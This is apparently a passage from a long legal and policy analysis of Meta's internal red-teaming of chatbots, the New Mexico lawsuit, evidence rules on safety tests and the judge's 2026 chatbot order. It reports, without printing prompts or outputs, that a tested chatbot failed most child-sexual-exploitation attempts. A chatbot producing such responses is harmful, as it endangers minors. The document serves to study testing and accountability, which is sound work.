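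The project shows that Meta had the money and staff to run tens of thousands of prompts from teenagers' accounts on finished products. Similar tests of its own chatbots would be far more informative about teenagers' safety than three percentages from an unnamed product. An internal document from Covalen, the contractor that managed the work, described the results as datasets for "model comparison and compliance". Comparing models would normally require Meta's own results on the same prompts, so Meta probably has them, but it doesn't appear to have published any.

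Comparing its chatbot with rivals could raise or lower Meta's standard for releasing a chatbot. If one rival answers a pregnant 13-year-old's question well, Meta's engineers know a good answer is possible and can require one from their own chatbot. But managers could also settle for being no worse than ChatGPT, even on subjects that ChatGPT handles badly. According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, Meta denies training its models on its rivals' replies, and the documents that WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with them.

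### When several reasons stop a product

A company without a binding gate will still block some products. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Its system for predicting users' ages, which was meant to keep sexual content away from children, had an alarming error rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) put the rate at about 10 percent, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* put it at 12 percent.

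But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. Advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent, some employees thought the project didn't fit the company's mission, and some investors saw little money in it. OpenAI could truthfully have said that tests revealed concerns and that it did not launch the product. Yet it might have launched it with the same test results if it had expected a much larger profit.

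### How much one block should change the estimate

A simple calculation shows how much an outsider can learn from a single block. All the numbers in it are invented.

Imagine 200 companies, each with a chatbot that has just done terribly on a child-safety test. Half have a binding gate, which stops such a product 95 percent of the time (people make mistakes and exceptions even under strict rules). The other half decide case by case, and stop it 60 percent of the time. So 95 companies with binding gates block their chatbots, and so do 60 of the others. If all we know about a company is that it blocked the chatbot, the chance that it has a binding gate is:

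95 ÷ (95 + 60) = 61 percent

We started at 50 percent, so the block has told us something, but not much.

Suppose each of those 155 companies has a second chatbot with equally bad results. Only 5 percent of the 95 companies with binding gates would release it, or about 5 companies, compared with 40 percent of the other 60, or 24 companies. If we learn that a company blocked the first chatbot and released the second, the chance that its gate is binding falls to about 17 percent. A release after a bad test is much stronger evidence than a block, because companies with binding gates would rarely release a chatbot with such results.

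Other assumptions give other answers:

| What we know or assume | Chance that the gate is binding |
|---|---|
| One block, but companies without a binding gate would stop such a bad product 90% of the time | 51% |
| Five blocks and no releases | 91% |
| At least one block among three equally bad products, with nothing known about the rest | 52% |
| At least one block among ten such products, with nothing known about the rest | 50% |

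The 51 percent result is awkward for Meta's defense because the worse the test results were, the less credit Meta's process deserves for the block. Even a fairly careless company would hesitate to release a chatbot that failed two-thirds of its tests on child sexual exploitation. If Meta had stopped a chatbot that narrowly missed the pass mark a week before a big launch, that would be stronger evidence that its safeguards work.

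The number of other tests and launches matters most, but it is unknown. On these numbers, a company that decided case by case whether to release ten terrible chatbots would release about four. Its spokesperson could still accurately say of any of the other six that the company had tested it, seen the problem and not launched it.

One reason to be less pessimistic about Meta is that the state's lawyers, not Meta, chose the June 2025 report from a huge collection of documents. They had a strong incentive to show the jury an equally bad report on a chatbot that Meta had undoubtedly released, and perhaps they had none. But chatbots were a side issue in their case, so they may not have looked very hard. They could also find results only for tests that Meta had run, so they would have found no failure rate for a chatbot released without testing.

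## Should a company's failed tests be used against it in court?

The June 2025 report did not exist when Torrez sued Meta, and Meta later tried to keep chatbots out of the case altogether. The state's lawyers had to obtain Meta's chatbot records and then be allowed to discuss them in front of the jury.

### How the report reached the jury

By August 2025, discovery had closed in the large California cases about social media and children. It was still open in New Mexico, Axios (2025) reported, so Torrez could keep collecting documents about products Meta had built since he sued. His lawyers then filed two motions. In one, they complained that Meta had not handed over all its internal chatbot records. The other concerned a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who accused the company's lawyers of interfering with research on young people's safety. Business Insider's *Meta balked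 at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reported that Meta's lawyers had already argued, in emails attached to the state's motions, that the records and testimony were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order.

Meta also argued in a filing on 10 October that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for discovery and four until trial. The state won the argument at a hearing on 7 November, though it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*.

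Meta's objection about relevance was reasonable, since Torrez had sued over feeds and notifications and himself later called the chatbot evidence tangential. The objection about time is less convincing for a document like the June 2025 report, which Meta's staff had finished four months before the filing. The state probably got the report through the November ruling, but Meta may have handed it over earlier.

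In January 2026 Meta asked Judge Biedscheid to bar any mention of chatbots at the trial, along with subjects such as self-harm and Zuckerberg's college website for rating classmates' looks. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026) that some of the requests were standard but the one about chatbots seemed "quite aggressive". He added that Meta might have had a reason he couldn't see from outside the case. (Lemley is not a neutral observer. He once defended Meta in a copyright lawsuit and then dropped the company as a client in disgust.)

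No news report appears to describe Biedscheid's ruling on the chatbot request. He can't have enforced a complete ban, because jurors heard McCoy give the failure rates on 16 February. He may have refused the request, put off deciding it, or allowed chatbot evidence for a limited purpose.

Under New Mexico's rules, the judge could exclude the figures, even if they were relevant, if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighed their value as evidence. Red-teaming results might meet that standard, because a juror who hears "66.8 percent" may think it refers to children's conversations instead of testers' attempts. But a judge can also address that danger by telling jurors what the number means, and Meta's lawyers could explain it in cross-examination.

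### The argument that lawsuits discourage testing

Suppose the railway company from the earlier example tests a new chatbot, finds that it promises refunds in 15 percent of attempts, and shelves it. A passenger misled by the company's older chatbot then sues, and her lawyer shows the jury that test result. Next time, the managers may run fewer tests, have the testers report by telephone, or ask the company's lawyers to commission the tests, hoping to keep the results confidential. Any of these would make faults harder for engineers to find and repair, so future passengers would be worse off.

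This worry became common after Meta lost two separate trials in the same week, in New Mexico and Los Angeles. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, wrote that the work of a company's own researchers "can become a liability". The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warned that companies may become less willing to study harm to users openly. Fortune reported that Torrez is preparing to sue another AI company over a chatbot that he said children have become emotionally attached to, and he will probably ask for that company's internal safety tests.

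Zuckerberg had considered doing less research well before these verdicts. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Meta's own studies had found Instagram harmful to teenage girls, he emailed senior colleagues to suggest that Meta do less of this work, and pointed out that Apple did not seem to study such harms, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. The email became public through the New Mexico case. Managers discussed centralizing the sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams, and favored centralizing, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

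The best evidence that lawsuits affect what researchers write down comes from the District of Columbia, which is also suing Meta. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams described four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. The lawyers advised removing findings about what Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use the research. They also advised blocking or redesigning studies of mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. Families and school districts were already suing Meta at the time.

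Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, so opponents can't see them. Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

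Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite result from Williams. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees and noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may advise on the direction and wording of research as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the two business groups filed in support of Meta, describes both rulings. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals nevertheless declined to step in, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not mean the appeal judges agreed with Williams.

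The business groups argue that companies need to speak frankly with lawyers, and that lawyers routinely warn employees against careless writing. They cite the guide *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some of this advice is harmless. A tester who writes "this is negligence" is giving a legal opinion she isn't qualified to give, and a lawyer can fairly ask her to describe the chatbot's answer instead. Telling her to leave out the failure rate would be harmful, because the engineers need it.

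Sending results through lawyers also hides less than managers might hope. The privilege covers requests for legal advice and the replies, but having a lawyer read a failure rate does not make it secret. In June 2026, the federal court in California again protected the lawyers' messages but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the disputed research slides, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Biedscheid also ordered Meta to hand over a previously privileged document on the day of opening statements, according to *Meta ordered by New Mexico to issue internal document in addiction case* (Hughes, 2026).

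### Sattizahn's allegation

Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led safety research on its virtual reality products from early 2022. He told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal studies to Congress in 2021. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) states that researchers on sensitive subjects had to show a lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. He said that after one of his studies found psychological harm to users, Meta removed the questions about it from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know.

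His most serious claim concerned Germany, where he said his team learned that children using Meta's headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs. He said Meta told him to erase the evidence. Sattizahn (2025) added in his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, that lawyers had edited the results in nearly all his reports after Haugen's disclosures and threatened researchers who objected.

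Meta called the claims made at the hearing "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never banned all research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). It also denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects or that they edited results. Meta said privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the mother had consented and that his team had not interviewed the child directly.

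He said that lawyers steered research away from the worst findings, not that Meta had stopped all research. A company could do that and still approve 180 studies, so the number of approved studies doesn't settle the dispute. Five other current and former employees joined his disclosure, which included sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents, so the allegation doesn't depend on his memory alone. The D.C. documents, which concern different research, also describe lawyers asking for changes.

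If Sattizahn is right, fear of exposure can make a company learn less about the harm it causes. But he was describing a reaction to a leak and a congressional hearing. A rule that kept test results out of court would not have prevented either, so it might not have changed Meta's behavior much. He also left Meta before the June 2025 tests, and his testimony was about surveys and interviews on virtual reality and social media. He offered no evidence that lawyers interfered with the red teaming of chatbots.

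The June 2025 report is evidence against the strongest version of the deterrence argument. Meta's testers ran those tests and recorded terrible results eighteen months after New Mexico sued, while other states were also suing. Meta's project to test rival chatbots was still running in April 2026, after the verdict, and that month the company published unflattering failure rates for Muse Spark. Lawsuits may still have affected which questions the testers asked or how they described the answers, which is much harder for an outsider to detect than a canceled test.

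### What a company risks by not testing

A company doesn't escape liability by not testing. In an ordinary negligence case, a manufacturer can be at fault for dangers it would have found with reasonable care. Similarly, New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers false statements that a company "knowingly" makes, and the state's courts include statements that the company should have discovered were false with reasonable diligence. McCoy accused Meta of releasing products without proper testing, so the state was already trying to use missing tests against the company.

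Still, a company can benefit legally from not knowing about a danger. The state could collect civil penalties under the Act only for willful violations, and a document showing that managers knew about a danger is more persuasive than an expert saying they should have known. A cynical manager might therefore prefer a few easy tests to thorough testing or none, because the company could then claim that it was careful and found nothing alarming.

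Internal test results may be the only evidence outsiders have of what a company knew. Common Sense Media could show that Meta AI gave dangerous answers, but not whether anyone at Meta had seen such answers before. If courts excluded internal tests, a company could learn that its chatbot fails two attempts in three, tell parents it is safe, and keep the results from a jury. Excluding the tests could encourage companies to run them, but this would be a serious drawback, particularly in a case about honesty.

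A company can also use a stopped launch in its own defense. Its lawyers can show the jury the failed test, the decision not to launch and the manager who made it, which is better proof of care than a general promise about safety. Stone made this argument on X, while Meta's lawyers had asked the judge to keep chatbots out of the trial. They may have feared that jurors would remember the percentages and forget the decision. But a company needs a record of the decision to make this argument, so telling staff to write less also weakens its defense.

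### The rule on later safety measures

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already addresses a similar problem. If a railway repairs a broken step the day after a passenger falls on it, a jury might treat the repair as an admission of fault, and a railway that expected this might leave the step broken. Under the rule, measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely therefore can't be used to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or a need for a warning. A judge may still admit evidence of them for other purposes, for example if the railway claims that a safer step was impossible to build.

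New Mexico's state courts have their own version, Rule 11-407, which applied in Biedscheid's courtroom. It also bars using a later safety measure to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but lets a court admit evidence of the measure for another purpose.

Meta would have had trouble using the rule to exclude the June 2025 report, because a test finds a danger without reducing it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the federal appeals court that covers New Mexico declined to extend the rule to tests and reports made after an accident. That decision interprets the federal rule and doesn't bind a state judge, and some other courts have been more willing to protect investigations that lead directly to a repair. But the wording of both the federal and state rules supports the distinction between finding a fault and fixing it.

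The rule also applies only to measures taken after somebody has been hurt, and a chatbot that was never released hurt nobody. If Meta was testing a replacement for a live chatbot, holding back the replacement did not make the live one safer. Meta's January 2026 pause on teenagers' access to AI characters fits the rule much better, because it restricted something that teenagers were already using.

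So the rule would have given Meta more protection for its later restrictions than for its test results. This makes sense if the aim is only to encourage repairs, but the rule does little to encourage companies to look for faults.

### Protected tests, compulsory reports and outside audits

Lawmakers could protect a company's test results from being used against it in court. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, has done this since the 1990s. A bank can send in testers who pose as borrowers of different races with similar finances and see whether its staff treat them alike. If the bank corrects any problem it finds, regulators and rejected applicants can't use the results against it in a case under the Act. The bank loses this protection if it makes the results public or cites them in its own defense.

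The testing that the lending law protects closely resembles red teaming, but the law does not cover chatbots, and no known American law gives AI companies the same protection for child-safety tests. If the lending law had applied, Meta would have had to choose between keeping its test results from the jury and discussing them publicly. It might have kept the June 2025 report out by proving that it had shelved the chatbot because of the tests, but it could have lost that protection because of Stone's post about what the tests revealed.

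A British proposal from November 2025 would protect authorized testers from criminal liability for creating child sexual abuse images when they check whether an AI model can produce them. It could cover tests of a chatbot that makes images, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the results in a lawsuit.

Compulsory reporting would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because a company could not avoid a bad result by declining to test. The Federal Trade Commission has used its existing powers to demand information from seven companies, including Meta, about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The inquiry covers how the companies test for harm before and after release, so it is the closest match to the problem in New Mexico. But it is a single inquiry, and the public may never see most of the answers.

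California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was signed in October 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law clearly covers child safety in chatbots built for companionship, such as many of Meta's AI characters, though a company might argue that it doesn't cover a general assistant. The law does not require companies to report failure rates, and the number of referrals is weak evidence of how often a chatbot should have made one and didn't.

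If a law required companies to report failure rates, they could lower those rates by writing easier prompts, so someone else would have to choose the test or run it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to assess risks such as harm to minors and undergo yearly independent audits. An assistant built into Instagram is probably covered as a feature of the platform, but it is less clear that the separate Meta AI app is. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also require outside audits of large social media platforms, but it was written for platforms built around users' posts. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that included independent child-safety audits of AI products and would have covered chatbots directly.

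Hiring an outsider does not guarantee openness. Sattizahn alleged that Meta had contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. An auditor would need to test the version of the chatbot that teenagers use and send the findings to a regulator as well as to the company.

A workable compromise would be to require a basic set of child-safety tests, with results that regulators and courts can see, and to give limited protection to any further tests a company chooses to run. To keep that protection, the company would have to fix the problems it found, as in lending. It should also lose the protection if it kept a chatbot with the same fault on the market or told the public that the chatbot was safe. Under these rules, Meta could have kept the June 2025 report out of court only by showing which product it had tested and what it did about the chatbots teenagers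 were already using.

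## What did the jury and judge decide, and does it bear on Meta's answer?

On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children in 1st wave*, reported that the jurors agreed with the state that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

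### What the jurors had to decide

The jurors considered whether particular statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis had misled people, and they used a checklist of problems that the state said Meta had failed to disclose. Lee gives three examples from the checklist: Meta's trouble enforcing its ban on children under 13, the amount of content about teen suicide, and the role of algorithms in promoting sensational or harmful posts. None of these is about chatbots, though the full checklist was longer. The jurors did not have to decide whether Meta's chatbots were safe, or whether Meta had launched the product in the June 2025 report.

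The jurors didn't explain how they arrived at 75,000. They had heard two figures of roughly that size. One expert witness estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. Another gave the state's monthly number of teenage Instagram users, which averaged 180,116 between 2018 and 2024, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. The jurors may have started from either figure or from neither, but they could have reached 75,000 without considering chatbots.

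### What tests of an unreleased product could prove

If Stone was right that Meta never launched the product, then no child used it, so it can't have added to the count of violations, and Meta can't have used it to take advantage of a child's inexperience.

The tests could still have helped the state prove what Meta knew, but the state would also have had to show that the tested chatbot resembled the ones Meta had released, for example by running on the same model. If the chatbots had little in common, parents would have had no particular need to know about the failed tests.

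The report's tests date from June 2025, so they can't show what Meta knew in 2023, when Torrez sued, or in 2024, the last year in the Instagram figures. If the jurors based their count on those figures, every teenager they counted had used Instagram before the report existed. The staff emails from early 2024 would have been better evidence of what Meta knew in that period, if the jurors saw them.

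The report could also have affected the size of the penalty, since the jurors were free to choose less than the maximum of $5,000 per violation. They might have wanted the maximum if they thought Meta had ignored the tests, or a smaller penalty if they believed Meta had stopped the launch because of them. But it isn't clear that anybody told the jury about that decision.

Nobody outside the jury room knows how much weight the report carried. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that the jurors deliberated for less than a day after a trial of nearly seven weeks. By 12 March the transcript had passed 11,000 pages, and McCoy's chatbot testimony took up at most a few hundred of them. Jurors can still remember one shocking percentage better than a week of testimony about notifications, so the small share of pages doesn't settle how much the report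 mattered.

The verdict may make people less inclined to believe Meta in general. It isn't direct evidence against Stone, because the jurors were judging statements by other people about other products.

### The judgment of 6 August

Biedscheid decided the public nuisance claim in August. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's penalty. The two total $942 million, the figure the state's justice department gave in *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*.

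Most of the fund, $420 million, is for treating children's mental health problems. Another $90 million is for screening and assessment, and the rest pays for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year plan. Biedscheid cut it to five years because a longer plan would have treated harms that don't exist yet, and he made further reductions because other social media companies share the blame.

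The judge treated the 75,000 violations in the jury's verdict as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, which the state had to prove to establish a public nuisance. He also wrote that the verdict "strongly established" Meta's failure to give people accurate and accessible information about its platforms. He did not connect either point to chatbots.

Under New Mexico law, Biedscheid could order remedies only for harm that was still happening or highly probable, so he had little reason to decide what had happened to one chatbot in the summer of 2025. There was nothing left to stop if Meta had shelved it, and even if Meta had released it, the remedy would depend on how the company's chatbots were behaving in 2026. His silence about the June 2025 report therefore does not indicate whether he believed Stone.

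### Levine's testimony

Only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs concern chatbots. The first, paragraph 33, is in a part about contact between adults and children on Meta's platforms. Relying on testimony from Brian Levine, the expert on online child exploitation, Biedscheid wrote that the harm "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way".

Levine testified on 7 May 2026, in the phase without a jury, so he can't have influenced the verdict. Biedscheid cites about eight pages of his testimony, which also cover why sexualized interactions with chatbots are dangerous for users under 18.

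This testimony is more useful than the June 2025 report for judging the chatbots people could use, because Levine was talking about Meta's chatbots in general rather than one unnamed product. But Biedscheid summarizes it in only one sentence and doesn't say which chatbots Levine meant, whether Levine had tested them himself, or how often the misuse succeeded. It matters which chatbots he meant, because by May Meta had announced its pause on AI characters for teenagers, while adults could still use them.

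### The order on chatbots

Biedscheid gave his reasoning and his order in the other three paragraphs, 157 to 159. He pointed out that Meta had spent considerable time in both phases explaining how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet he wrote that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using chatbots as instructed. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and other users would misuse chatbots, maliciously or mischievously, in ways that harm themselves or others.

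He then ordered Meta to do two things in New Mexico:

- prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots
- prevent adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualized or romantic interaction with someone under 18

The first rule turns what Meta said in July about its assistant into a legal duty, and it also applies to AI characters. The rule for adults resembles what Sinha and Davis wanted in 2024.

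Biedscheid's chatbot order covers all users under 18, while his limits on push notifications apply only to accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to minors. Under a literal reading, Meta would break the chatbot order if a 15-year-old who had entered an adult's birthdate had a romantic conversation with an AI character. The word "discuss" in the order is also very broad. A mother who asked Meta AI for advice about her daughter's first boyfriend would be discussing a romantic interaction with a minor. Biedscheid surely didn't mean to forbid that, but a cautious company might program its chatbot to refuse.

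The order is also narrow because it covers only sexual and romantic conversations. A chatbot could do as badly on suicide and self-harm, or on violent crime and hate, as the one in the June 2025 report without violating the order.

Biedscheid also specified no failure rate, prompts or method for measuring whether Meta's chatbots comply. By contrast, he ordered Meta to report its current detection rate for new child sexual abuse material and improve that rate by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. For chatbots, "prevent" presumably means zero failures, which no chatbot is known to have achieved under determined testing, so the state and Meta may argue about how many failures amount to a violation.

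### Foreseeable misuse and Meta's argument

Biedscheid's finding makes it hard to defend the claim that only testers try to provoke violating responses, which is how a reader could easily take Meta's statement to Axios about red teaming. If a company should expect teenagers to misuse a chatbot out of mischief, and some adults to misuse it out of malice, then a tester who does the same is imitating real users.

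Meta's own testing supports Biedscheid's conclusion. A company tests whether a chatbot will take part in child sexual exploitation because it expects somebody to try. That is hard to reconcile with surprise, a year later, that users had tried. Biedscheid considered evidence from both phases, so he could have cited the June 2025 report as proof that Meta had foreseen the misuse, but he didn't need it to reach his conclusion.

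A reasonable objection is that most of the workarounds Meta described to the court were probably simple, such as entering a false birthdate, whereas a red team may write hundreds of prompts and refine the ones that nearly work. Few teenagers have that much patience. The finding is therefore better evidence about crude or moderately persistent misuse than about the most elaborate attacks. The June 2025 prompts are secret, so we can't tell which kind they resembled.

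The finding doesn't contradict Meta's literal claim either, because something can be foreseeable without being frequent. Biedscheid gave no estimate of how many people misuse Meta's chatbots, and he didn't discuss red teaming.

### WhatsApp and the refusal of a monitor

Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp from his orders. He found that it did not contribute to the nuisance, because it doesn't recommend people or posts to its users as Instagram and Facebook do. That reasoning fits the main problem in the case, algorithms that introduced children to predatory adults, but it fits chatbots less well. Meta AI is also available in WhatsApp, and a teenager can open it there without an algorithm recommending anyone.

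The chatbot order refers to "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" without naming an app, so the state could argue that it covers the assistant everywhere. But Biedscheid wrote elsewhere in the judgment that his orders "apply to Facebook and Instagram and do not apply to WhatsApp." On the more natural reading, the same conversation could violate the order on Instagram but not on WhatsApp. It is less clear whether the order covers the separate Meta AI app, which he didn't mention. These limits may matter little if Meta gives the assistant the same safeguards in every app.

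The state had also asked for an independent child-safety monitor, but Biedscheid refused, calling the proposal vague. Returning to the comparison with a polluting factory, he wrote that a monitor would normally measure the pollution and report whether it was within set limits, but this one would also have chosen which pollutants to test for and how much of each to allow. He preferred to give Meta objective requirements and let the state come back to court if the company didn't meet them.

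That approach suits a rule such as the ban on push notifications to minors between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., which anyone with a phone can check. It suits the chatbot order less well, because a chatbot's answers vary and a few good ones are weak evidence of compliance. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, but Biedscheid didn't require it to publish failure rates or let outsiders run the tests. The state can ask any agency or outside expert to review Meta's compliance, so it could test the chatbots from decoy accounts, much as it did when investigating Instagram. Biedscheid also left open the possibility of appointing a monitor for a particular requirement that keeps causing disputes.

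### The appeal

Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the judgment. After the August ruling, it said it would keep defending itself against "claims that misrepresent the facts", according to *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case* in Becker's Behavioral Health. As of early December 2026, no appeal court is known to have ruled on the verdict or the judgment. The five-year period for Meta's obligations pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses.

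Section 230 will probably be central to Meta's appeals from the March verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles, which Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts* described as a possible test of the law's limits. Biedscheid refused to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendation algorithms, partly because such orders might conflict with Section 230 or the First Amendment. His chatbot order restricts the output of Meta's software, but he didn't discuss either law in that part of the judgment.

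Section 230 may be a weak defense there, since a chatbot's answers are not users' posts. A free-speech argument might have a better chance, especially against the broad word "discuss".

An appeal is unlikely to settle whether Meta launched the product. Appeal judges mostly look for legal errors in the existing record and don't hear new witnesses. They might describe the June 2025 report if Meta argues that the jury should never have heard about chatbots. If they ordered a new trial, Meta's lawyers would get another chance to ask McCoy what he meant by "deployed".

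This appeal is separate from the dispute over a much larger penalty, the $25 billion that New Mexico won from Meta in October 2026 in a case about the handling of user data. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reported that legal experts expected Meta to have good grounds for reducing that penalty.

### The settlement with other states

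On 26 August, less than three weeks after Biedscheid's judgment, Meta agreed to settle similar claims with other attorneys general. The agreement came in the second week of a trial in Oakland involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, 2026). It was worth $17 billion and still needed the court's approval when California announced it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

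Meta's summary of the settlement lists no chatbot terms, and California described the changes as applying to Instagram and Facebook, though the full agreement could include a minor provision that the summaries omit. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", which suggests he thought the problem still needed attention. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected attorneys general to put more pressure on chatbot developers.
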